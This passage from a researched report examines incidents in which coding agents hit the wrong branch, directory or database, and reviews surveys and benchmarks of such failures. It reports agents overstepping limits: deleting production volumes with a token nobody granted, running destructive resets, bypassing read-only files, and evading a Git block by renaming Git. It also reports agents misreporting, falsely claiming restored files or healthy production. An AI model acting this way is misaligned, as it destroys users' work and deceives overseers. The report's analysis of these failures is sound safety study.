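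An agent could plausibly mistake the user's or another agent's uncommitted changes for its own, because Git doesn't record who made them. In a shared folder, `git status` lists everyone's changed files together. An agent can compare the list with the files it remembers editing, but that doesn't separate its changes from another agent's if both edited the same file.

A Cursor user described such a conflict in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*. The user had substantial uncommitted changes and asked for a large refactor. The main agent gave overlapping files to several subagents, which overwrote one another's edits. According to the report, the agent then tried to recover with commands such as `git reset --hard`, which also wiped out the user's earlier uncommitted work. It went on to rewrite the lost code without first asking for a commit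 or other saved copy.

An agent can also discard changes file by file with `git restore`, which replaces a file's current contents with an earlier version. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Codex used it to remove a user's unrelated edits so that a pull request would look "clean", though it could have kept them out of the pull request by not committing them. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent had discarded a user's uncommitted changes with this command, and called it a known issue. They advised the user to save such changes in Git before giving the agent any task that involves Git.

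These reports are not always right about the cause. The reporter of Claude Code issue 40710 blamed the agent for repeated hard resets, but later traced them to a separate tool they had built and were testing on the same computer.

Anthropic's documentation recommends a separate worktree for each parallel session. A hard reset in one worktree then does not affect uncommitted files in the others. But according to Git's manual, all the worktrees share the same branches, although each keeps its own record of which branch is checked out.

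The worktrees also share the *stash*, where `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside. By default, `git stash pop` takes the most recent entry and applies it to the current worktree. Suppose Ana's agent stashes edits in one worktree, and then a second agent stashes its own in another. The first agent's next `git stash pop` will bring back the second agent's edits, even if both agents are in the right directory and on the right branch.

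A separate worktree also helps only while the agent stays in it. Cursor has had a bug that could make an agent lose track of its worktree and switch back to the main copy. Zhong and colleagues list a related report that Claude Code ignored its Git rules after compaction and copied commits from the wrong branches.

### What Git can recover

Git can usually recover commits but little else, so the loss depends more on whether the work was committed beforehand than on how drastic the command looks.

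| What the agent did | What usually survives | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a local branch | Its commits, for a limited time | The commits, if nobody restores them in time |
| Deleted a remote branch | Commits in other copies of the repository | Commits that no other copy contains |
| Removed a worktree with `--force` | The branch and its commits | Uncommitted and untracked files |
| Pushed extra commits to `main` | The earlier commits on `main` | Nothing, though other people may already have used the new commits |
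| Ran a hard reset | Commits, and most untracked files | Uncommitted changes to tracked files |

When `git branch -D` deletes a local branch, it prints the identifier of the branch's last commit, which should still be in the agent's transcript. For a deleted branch named `search` whose last commit was `3f2a91c`, `git branch search 3f2a91c` recreates it. Git normally keeps commits that no branch contains for at least a couple of weeks before deleting them. Deleting a remote branch prints only its name, so someone has to find a copy of the repository that still has the commits. In Anthropic's branch case, any colleague who had recently downloaded a deleted branch would probably still have had its commits.

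After an ordinary push to `main`, `git revert` can undo the unwanted changes by adding a new commit. But if the company releases its software automatically from `main`, customers may already have received those changes. A force-push can remove commits from the server's branch. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code rebased another contributor's branch and force-pushed it, against its own instructions. The contributor probably still had the original commits on their computer.

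Commits often survive a hard reset too. Git's *reflog* records where a branch and its worktree recently pointed, including before the reset. In another report in the survey, Claude Code twice ran `git reset --hard` on startup, discarding unpushed commits and uncommitted work. The commits may have been recoverable through the reflog, but the reflog contains no copy of uncommitted edits.

After the Mergify deletion, Claude Code reassured Gaubert that the branches still existed and only the working directories were gone. That was true, but the branches ended at his last commits and the missing work was newer. He wrote that he had "no reflog, no stash". Removing a worktree also deletes its own reflog, a limitation Nguyễn acknowledged in *worktree remove* when adding the command to Git. A reflog would not have recovered the uncommitted edits anyway, but a stash would have, because Git stores it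 with the shared history and not in the worktree's folder.

Some uncommitted work can be recovered because Git stores a copy of a file's contents as soon as someone runs `git add` to prepare it for a commit. `git fsck --lost-found` can often find that copy after a hard reset or the removal of a worktree, though without the file's name. Gaubert doesn't say whether he had run `git add` on any of his files, and the summary has no such detail about the two days of Pulumi work.

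In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a Cursor user called Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported that his uncommitted changes had vanished during an agent session of about two and a half hours, in which the agent had modified more than 25 files. The agent carried on without noticing. To the user, this looked much like a hard reset, but Cursor had stashed the changes before clearing them from the folder. Cursor replied that the cause appeared to be a bug in one of the program's internal operations, and that `git stash pop` should restore the changes.

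Letting the same agent attempt the recovery is risky. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code deleted a user's unstaged files while reorganising commits, presented old files as the recovered ones and then deleted everything again. In another, Codex deleted uncommitted files twice and falsely claimed to have restored them from Git. A user can check such a claim by comparing the restored files with the last commit. If they are identical, the agent has recovered only what Git already had.

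## How do changes meant for a test system reach the production database?

Git can restore committed code, but it doesn't store the rows in a live database. Companies protect those rows partly by giving the staging system its own servers, accounts and addresses. Replit's agent lacked that separation because development and production shared one database. Even when the systems are separate, an identifier, a file or a setting can direct an agent from staging to production.

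### A volume identifier at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with the cloud company Railway on a *volume*, a kind of virtual disk. Railway's API can find a volume from its identifier alone, but a person can't tell from an identifier like `3d2c42fb-...` whether the volume belongs to staging or production.

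Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS and posts as lifeof_jer, writes that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which required a *token*, a string that serves as a program's password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for everything in the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

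When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the identifier. If they shared it, the agent could have had the correct identifier for staging and still destroyed production. Otherwise, it had picked production's volume by mistake. Neither Crane nor Railway says which happened.

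Nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume, so by the test used for the earlier cases, the deletion would have been outside the request even if the volume had held only staging data. Besides mistaking the target, the agent ignored an instruction. Its explanation opens by quoting a rule never to guess, and Crane says that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive Git commands, which fits less well because deleting a volume isn't a Git command.

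The evidence that the agent held this mistaken belief is its own explanation, which calls for the same caution as the Replit agent's confession. But the belief fits the circumstances, since an agent trying to repair a login in staging would have little reason to delete live data on purpose.

### What PocketOS lost and recovered

Going by Crane's post, the deletion happened on 24 April 2026, since he places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. When he wrote the post more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

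Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's statement on the incident, that Railway later recovered the database and PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The three-month gap PocketOS faced that weekend was therefore temporary.

The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that the agent destroyed the volume and its backups at once. Abdelwahab writes that the request made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for all its customers. He doesn't say which kind of backup Railway used for the recovery. At least one recent copy must have survived, so the agent can't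 have deleted every backup.

### Who was responsible at PocketOS?

Crane mostly blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway, which let a token he had made for domains delete a production volume without confirmation. He says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, and that Crane's token had the widest access possible. He concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which type to choose.

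Even a narrower token might not have saved the data. If the domains belonged to the live service, Crane needed a token that worked in production. Abdelwahab describes limits by type of operation only in a login scheme for third-party apps.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But the same request had deleted another customer's volume on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that the API deletes volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation says. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted through the dashboard. A careful user could have discovered this difference, but it was easy to miss.

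Railway has since changed the API, announcing on 1 May that volumes deleted through it would also remain recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab describes the change as covering "all deletes", which may be too broad. Deleting a whole project through the API or command line is immediate and permanent, according to a reply to Subham in the undated support thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*.

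Other people put more of the blame on Crane. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. But Crane and Railway both say that nobody gave the agent the token. It found one that someone had carelessly left accessible. In *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News discussion started by jeremyccrane, a user called 827a wrote that you can't blame an AI for misbehaving any more than you can blame a tractor for ploughing over a groundhog's den.

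PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes someone who answered this kind of criticism by asking whether a crash is the driver's fault if the airbags he paid for don't exist. The comparison fits Cursor, which had advertised a guardrail, better than Railway, whose documentation described the deletion as permanent.

Abdelwahab also argues that a person knows production from staging even when an API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't. But the GitLab engineer knew the difference between his two servers and still emptied the wrong one. Unlike him, the agent used a credential intended for something else to delete data when nobody had requested a deletion.

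### The state file at DataTalks.Club

Terraform is a program that creates cloud resources, such as servers and databases, from a written configuration. It keeps a *state file* that lists the real resources belonging to that configuration. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed, and `terraform apply` makes them. `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file.

Like `rm -rf *`, the command `terraform destroy` doesn't specify what it will delete. If someone swaps the state file, the same command deletes different resources.

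Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data skills, and hosts its course platform on AWS. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Claude Code deleted the platform on 26 February 2026 while he was moving another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He had decided to add the new site to the platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he went ahead.

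Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.

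While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent then unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent next said that it couldn't finish the deletion with the AWS tool, and that destroying the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

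| Command | State file in use | What the command acted on |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform apply` | No record of the platform | New copies of resources that already existed |
| Deletions with the AWS tool | Not used | Resources that the agent had picked out as duplicates |
| `terraform destroy` | The old file from the archive | The live course platform |

Terraform had created both the live platform and the duplicates, so the agent's argument applied to both. If the agent had run `terraform destroy` before it unpacked the archive, the command would have deleted the duplicates listed in the new state file. Because the old state file from the archive was in place, the command deleted the live platform, including the database, the network and the load balancers. It probably did not delete any remaining duplicates, since the old file did not list them.

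This is an unusually clear case of a misresolved target. Grigorev had asked for a deletion, and the command would have been within his request if the state file had listed only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that kept the automation from correctly identifying what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing state file was back by the time of the deletion. Terraform correctly identified the production system, and the agent instructed it to destroy that system.

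The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automated backups disappeared with the database, which Grigorev hadn't expected. AWS's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had bought a higher level of support to get a faster response, which added about 10 percent to his bill.

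### Grigorev's share of the blame

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes, explaining that he had let the agent run Terraform commands and relied on backups he hadn't fully tested. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he calls the incident embarrassing because he teaches Terraform. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also blames improper supervision.

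The Hacker News user grizmaldi was harsher, writing in reply to dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, that it doesn't matter whether a person or a bot runs Terraform, because the point of having two steps is to read the plan before applying it. `terraform destroy` also normally lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type `yes`. The list would have included Grigorev's live database, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that wait.

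The agent still deserves some criticism, though Grigorev offers little. He had given it the archive for comparison, but it made the archived file the active one. It then switched from a method that named each resource to one that named none. But Claude had recommended the separate setup that would have kept the course platform out of reach, so Grigorev had less reason than most users to complain of bad advice.

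He faults his own setup for making the database too easy to delete, and he has added deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He doesn't hold AWS responsible, whose support staff said the request had explicitly told it to delete everything, including the backups.

### Test programs that load a live address

A *connection string*, such as the value of `DATABASE_URL` in the earlier `DROP TABLE` example, contains a database's address and usually the login details for it. Like a capability, it combines a reference to a resource with permission to use it. But a program that connects to whatever `DATABASE_URL` contains hasn't chosen a particular database, so the wrong string gives it the wrong database's address and permission to damage that database.

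Many projects keep the string in a text file called `.env`, which their programs load at startup. Suppose Ana sets `DATABASE_URL` to the production address in her terminal to look up a customer's order. Later she starts an agent from the same terminal and asks it to run the shop's tests. The tests load `.env.test`, which contains the test database's address. But many programs that load such files don't replace a variable that already has a value, so the tests connect to production. If they clear the `orders` table, as tests often do to start fresh, they delete the shop's real orders.

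On 13 July 2026, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing production data after he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests, whose clean-up step executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`. This command empties the `users` table and every table that refers to it. The project's test database address pointed to the live database, hosted by the database company Neon.

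eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the model said it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". This agrees with the summary about the tests but doesn't explain the address. If the summary is right, a colleague who ran the same tests would have emptied the same tables. The agent misresolved the target, because the clean-up would have been harmless on a real test database, but the false label was already in the project. The agent's own contribution was to run tests with a destructive clean-up step without checking where they would connect.

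OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions that month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* says OpenAI promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission modes. But the explanation Willison quotes concerns the `HOME` variable and deleted files, so it doesn't account for what happened to Lemos's database.

A tool's error messages can add to the danger when an agent is connected to the wrong database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a report involving Claude Code in which the `.env` file pointed to production and a request about one database field ended with the loss of 87 tables. Madden works on Prisma, a toolkit programmers use to manage a database's structure. He points out that when such tools block a destructive change, the error message often includes the option that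 overrides the block, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to make the command succeed can use that option as if it were the next step of a repair.

### The emptied database at Wisp

Wisp, a company that sells blogging software, has published much better evidence about how an agent reached its production database. The first sign was that users logged in and received new accounts. There was no mass deletion in the logs and no faulty release. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (2026) explains how the company reconstructed the cause, starting with PostgreSQL's records about its own tables.

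| What Wisp found | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| The only three user accounts were all created after the loss | No earlier account had survived |
| Prisma's list of past changes to the database was missing | A command had reset the structure, not just deleted rows |
| PostgreSQL had no size estimates for the main tables and had counted almost no deleted rows | The tables themselves were new |
| Tables that Prisma didn't manage still held months of data | A Prisma command was responsible |

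Wisp then ruled out its automated release system, which used only two non-destructive Prisma commands. A search for production addresses led to a temporary Git worktree on a developer's computer. The worktree contained a `.env` file with full production credentials, left over from an earlier debugging session. A worktree keeps an agent's files separate from other people's, but it doesn't stop the agent from connecting to the production database if someone has put a production address in it.

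Claude Code had been running in that worktree. It saves a transcript of each session, and the computer held nearly 2,000 of them. Wisp searched these for destructive Prisma commands and found one session from the right time, in which the agent had run:

`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

Just before the command, the agent wrote that it would make "Read-only checks only". Afterwards it reported that production was "completely healthy". According to the transcript, the command ran at 14:32:39 UTC. The first new user account appeared 72 seconds later.

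Wisp quotes only short pieces of the transcript, and its article also advertises its product. But a recorded command and a database whose condition matches what that command does support its account. The agent's words are more useful here than in the PocketOS case because it wrote them before anyone had accused it.

The agent hadn't confused production with staging. The variable was called `PROD`, and the agent referred to the database as production when it had finished. Its mistake was about what the command would do. The last option, `--shadow-database-url`, designated the live database as disposable, so Prisma wiped it. The test for a misresolved target considers only mistakes about which object is which, so it doesn't cover this case well.

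### Prisma's shadow database

A *migration* is a recorded change to a database's structure, such as adding a column for phone numbers. Running a project's migrations in order should produce the current structure. Before version 8, according to Madden, Prisma planned new migrations by replaying the old ones in a second database, the *shadow database*. It could then compare the result with the real database or with the structure the programmer wanted.

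The shadow database has to start empty, so Prisma wipes it at the beginning of each run without asking. Usually Prisma also creates the database and removes it afterwards, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so the programmer has to supply the address of an empty one.

Wisp's command used Prisma's `migrate diff` to compare the project's recorded migrations with the live database. The production address was correct for one side of that comparison, but the agent also gave it for the shadow database, possibly because it had no other address. Prisma then cleared the production database to replay the migrations. The command looks like a harmless comparison to a reader who doesn't know what a shadow database is.

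The same thing can happen without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, which mentions none, azarapersi describes running `migrate diff` with a production address in the same place and losing every table. The database had been healthy, with 66 migrations applied, and the user had no backups. According to an automated reply, Railway couldn't restore data lost through a user's own actions.

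### The Supabase database of July 2026

A developer lost a live database hosted by Supabase about ten minutes after he started using Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 28 July 2026. According to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), an article on a security company's website, he had given the agent broad access to the database and told it to run whatever commands it needed to repair the project's structure and content.

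AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) says that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database, and that Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Madden explains how a wrong shadow database address can erase live data, writes that the danger is "not a hypothetical", and gives the same Supabase loss as his example. He adds that programmers configure the shadow database by hand on services like Supabase. But he cites only posts on X and doesn't give the command.

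The shadow database is therefore the reported cause, but nobody has confirmed this independently. The incident summary relies on the developer's report, and there is no published transcript or PostgreSQL record like the evidence from Wisp. If the command comes from the explanation the agent gave after the deletion, someone would still need to check it against the session's log. The account is plausible, though, because the same mistake had already emptied databases for Wisp and azarapersi.

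### Blaming the tool, the permissions or the agent

Madden argues that losses like these are "tool failures", not agent failures. Database tools have long relied on users knowing which commands are dangerous, and agents make the same mistakes as people, only faster. His employer has a commercial interest in this argument, since Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. But azarapersi's mistake supports him, because a tool that accepts a full production database as its scratch space and wipes it without a prompt is dangerous for anyone who gets one address wrong.

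Prisma had already warned users in its documentation not to use the same address for both databases, because Prisma might delete all their data. Madden answers that warnings don't work on agents. Here the warning was on a documentation page and the command gave no prompt, so an agent that never opened the page would not have seen a warning.

Wisp instead blames its own permissions. Its *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* says that the agent acted within its credentials, and that the first remedy is to give agents a read-only database account. PostgreSQL would then have rejected the command to drop the tables, whatever the agent believed about it. The developer in the Supabase case bears a similar responsibility if he gave the agent unrestricted access to live data.

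But Wisp goes too far when it says that the agent "had no way to know that difference mattered". The agent knew it was working on production and had described its task as read-only. Better permissions would have contained the agent's mistake, but the agent could also have looked up what the option did before using it on production.

Prisma had added some protection before these reports. In August 2025, it announced that its command-line program could recognise several coding agents, including Claude Code, and would ask for explicit confirmation if one tried to run `prisma migrate reset --force` (Prisma, 2025). It extended the check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss` on 17 July 2026, eleven days before the Supabase loss (Prisma, 2026). Both commands contain words, such as "reset" or "data loss", that show they are destructive. A check on those two commands wouldn't stop `migrate diff`,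 which destroys data only when someone gives it the wrong address.

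## How often does this happen, and what do the data leave out?

Nobody has published a figure for how often coding agents act on the wrong branch, directory or database. The public evidence consists of collected complaints, which show what can go wrong, and laboratory tests, which show how agents behave in situations researchers chose. Neither includes a count of ordinary sessions, so they can't be used to calculate how often the problem occurs in everyday use.

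### The survey of 290 reports

The main collection of complaints is the survey by Zhong and colleagues, which covers 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues (205), and the rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government register of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini CLI for 32 and Copilot for 28. The remaining 35 involve eight other harnesses.

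Many of the 290 entries don't describe a loss. The researchers sorted them into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The list includes a complaint that Codex asked for approval before every command and a request for clearer warning labels on destructive commands.

Zhong and colleagues read 100 of the 290 reports to define the causes, and an agent then labelled all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest by hand and revised the definitions as they went. Their description of the method gives no rate of agreement, so it's hard to judge how much the counts would change if someone else labelled the reports.

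| Label | Reports | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The agent does something other than what the user asked, such as deleting files it should have archived |
| Wrong scope | 50 | The agent understands the task but does too much |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | The agent understands the task but writes the command incorrectly |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | The agent has a rule and doesn't follow it |
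| Evicted instruction | 28 | The rule has dropped out of the agent's context |

A report can have more than one label, so the first three counts add up to 153 but cover only 130 reports, and the last two add up to 66 but cover only 56.

The categories overlap more when the survey assigns causes to the model, the harness and the user. The model contributed to the loss in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of approval prompts in 105. The 218 reports include harnesses that were too strict as well as too lax, so they do not show that harnesses cause three quarters of all losses. Strict harnesses are counted because Zhong and colleagues argue that constant prompts and blocked commands push users to switch the protection off.

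The figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each leaves out the reports in which the relevant fact was unknown:

- Of the reports with a known scope, 42 percent involved harm outside the project. This consists of system files (15 percent), the user's other files (14 percent) and secrets such as passwords (13 percent).
- As mentioned earlier, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the reports with a known reaction.
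- Of the reports with a known outcome, 40 percent describe a loss that the user couldn't fully recover. In 23 percent everything was lost, and in 17 percent only part of it. Recovery was easy in 31 percent and took considerable effort in 29 percent.

Almost a quarter of those 207 reports are demonstrations of attacks. These often involve trying to steal a password or key, so they probably raise the share of harm outside the project. Leaving out secrets such as passwords and keys lowers that share to 29 percent.

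### Wrong targets within the survey's categories

The survey has no "wrong target" label. It puts the clearest cases, such as the tilde and quoting errors, under "incorrect tool use". "Wrong scope" includes some too, along with cases in which the agent knew exactly what it was touching. One example under that label is an agent that searched a user's whole home directory for a database file instead of searching the project. "Wrong goal" mostly covers wrong operations, such as changing a test so that it passes instead of fixing the program.

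Faults in the harness, such as the lost working directory in Claude Code issue 17410, are harder to classify. The survey's harness categories cover failed guardrails and policies that didn't suit the task, but not a harness that sends a correct command to the wrong place.

The survey's list of sources describes each report in a sentence or so, which allows a rough count. In about 20 of the 290 reports, an action clearly hit the wrong target because of a path, a working directory, a link or the way a shell read the command. About 15 more descriptions are too short to classify, so this kind of error accounts for between 7 and 12 percent of the reports. The count is this report's own, and a second reader would probably get a somewhat different number.

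Several of the 20 add variations on mechanisms described earlier:

- An agent in the harness OpenCode ran `rmdir` on something called `nul`, a name that Windows reserves for itself, and deleted all the project folders on a K: drive.
- Claude Code followed junctions while removing worktrees and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.
- Cursor, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, added the home directory as an extra argument to `rm -rf`, much as Claude Code did on LovesWorkin's Mac.
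- Copilot created files in a Windows folder when the project was in WSL, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Two separate reports describe this.

A new file in the wrong folder, like the ones Copilot misplaced, is usually just a nuisance, and most people who find one probably move it without telling anyone.

### SWE-Misbehavior

Controlled tests record how many times the agent tried, which a collection of complaints can't show. Three studies from the second half of 2026 test coding agents on ordinary requests, with no attacker involved.

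*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject. It is a set of about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real code repositories. In each task, an agent has to write a function, delete or move code, or run and test it. Automatic checks then look for 11 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

In one of these tasks, "Delete Irrelevant File", the agent has to work out which file the user means. The researchers added a file from an unrelated project to a folder of two to nine source files. The added file was recognisable by its *imports*, the lines that load code from other files, because they pointed to files that weren't there. The agent received the folder's path and a request to remove the file that didn't belong. Deleting any other file counts as misresolving the target in the sense used here, and Do and colleagues found that agents did this when they skipped the imports.

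The study's main results combine this task with three others: deleting a named file, moving a function to a new file and moving a function to an existing file. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs in which an agent deleted at least one file it hadn't been asked to delete. All the harnesses in the table are open source.

| Harness | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
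| smolagents | 24.0 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| OpenHands | 16.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Agno | 12.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 12 percent of runs.

GPT-5 made unrequested deletions twice as often in the smolagents harness as in the Agno harness. But Agno's low rates aren't evidence that it is safe, because its agents failed between 70 and 90 percent of the file tasks, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to delete the wrong thing.

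These percentages include more than wrong targets. An agent might move a function correctly and then delete the old file because it looked unnecessary, which would be an unrequested action. For Claude Code, this may even be more common than deleting the wrong file. It deleted files without being asked in 24 of its 200 runs but failed the task in only 4. Deleting the wrong file in "Delete Irrelevant File" should count as failing, so at most 4 of those 24 runs could have involved that mistake, if the scoring was right. The scoring may be wrong, because a language model judged whether each run had failed and agreed with human reviewers only 72 percent of the time.

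Do and colleagues report that agents misread the files they depended on in up to 98.5 percent of cases. This figure also needs careful reading, because the measure counts agents that looked at more files than the researchers considered necessary as well as agents that looked at too few. Reading an extra file takes a little time, whereas failing to read one can lead an agent to delete the wrong thing. The 98.5 percent figure comes from tasks in which the agent had to run or test a function, where a wrong deletion is less likely.

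Adding written rules to the prompt, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, did not consistently reduce unrequested deletions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over all tasks, the deletion rate fell from 7.0 to 4.5 percent in OpenHands but rose from 3.3 to 5.0 percent in smolagents. Newer models have since replaced the 2025 models tested, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

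### VeriHarm-Bench

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and measures how often an agent completes a task and does damage along the way. In one example, the user wants the contents of `file2.txt` added to the end of `file1.txt`, with a script that can run several times without adding the same text again. The agent adds the text and then empties `file2.txt`. The next run has nothing left to add, but the user never asked the agent to change `file2.txt`.

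Four agents attempted 150 such tasks. On average, they completed 95.1 percent of them, but in 58.2 percent of all tasks they both completed the task and caused the specific harm being tested for. Claude Opus 4.8 did this most often, in 72.0 percent of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 (56.2 percent), GPT-5.5 Pro (53.7 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (50.7 percent).

Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had already led an agent to do damage, so the 58 percent is not the rate of damage in ordinary work. They started from 200 harmless programming tasks. A language model made a small change to the wording of each, such as leaving out a restriction or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a check for the harm it expected. An agent then tried the task. If it did no harm, the model revised the wording and the agent tried again, up to five times. This process produced 1,046 harmful cases, and the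 final test contains the 150 that scored best for quality.

The search results show more clearly how much the selection matters. The first rewording led to harm in 16 or 21 percent of attempts, depending on which model rewrote the tasks. After up to five rewordings, the figure was 64 or 71 percent. A model chose even the first rewording to cause trouble, so the rate for the original tasks could be much lower.

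Some of the harms counted in the test may not be real harms. Human reviewers examined 25 of the 150 tasks and accepted 21 as realistic requests with a correct check for an outcome that the user wouldn't expect. If the other tasks are similar, about 24 of the 150 have a defect. The test may also miss some harm, because each task checks for only one kind, and an agent that avoided it might have done other damage.

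VeriHarm-Bench measures a problem similar to acting on the wrong target. The agent that emptied `file2.txt` knowingly emptied the file it meant to, so this was an unrequested action. In a few of the 150 tasks, an agent could confuse two objects, but the checks examine only the files afterwards, so they can't distinguish a deliberate change from an accidental one.

### Continuation audits

Another weakness of tests like these is that a model may recognise an artificial task and behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, try to avoid this by starting from a real recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent. They cut the session partway through and have another language model, the *auditor*, play the programmer from there. The auditor writes both the user's messages and the results of the agent's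 commands, and steers the conversation towards a prepared situation.

The study used 100 recorded sessions, three situations and three models, for a total of 900 audits. No model stated outright in any of them that it was being tested.

In the first situation, the user only asks questions, such as why a piece of code is slow, and the test records whether the agent changes any files. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In the second, the user's password or token no longer works, and a colleague's is stored in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, depending on the model. In the third, the task requires a change to a file marked read-only, and agents bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 audits.

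A file can be read-only because of a simple mistake in someone's settings, so Lim and Neo repeated the last situation with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then stopped getting round the protection altogether. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 audits, in at least one of them after acknowledging the rule. It ignored an instruction in those 13 audits, whereas most of the earlier cases were actions nobody had requested.

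None of the three situations tests whether an agent can find the right target. The colleague's token comes closest. The agents often noted that it belonged to another account, but it's unclear whether they understood that the account was another person's. An agent that thought it was the user's second account has confused one account with another. The figure of 1 to 6 percent also understates how often agents use the token after finding it, since in some audits the agent never came across it.

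The method would have trouble detecting most of the accidents in the earlier sections, even if the audit set up a suitable situation. Whether a command hits the wrong target often depends on the real state of a computer, such as the shell's current directory or a junction on the disk. These audits don't use a real computer, so if an agent runs `rm -rf build` in the wrong folder, the auditor has to notice the mistake and make up the consequences.

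### What model developers report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document about its abilities, tests and known faults. Lim and Neo quote several from 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rare attempts to get around restrictions, including one in which the model evaded a block on Git commands by giving Git another name. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job running. Moonshot writes in a blog post that its model Kimi K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when a user's intent is ambiguous.

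These examples don't show how often agents act this way. They involve agents that exceeded their authority, and neither of the two actions was a deletion. Copying the tokens resembles the start of the PocketOS incident, where an agent also used a token that nobody had given it for the task, but the examples as quoted don't suggest that either model mistook one object for another.

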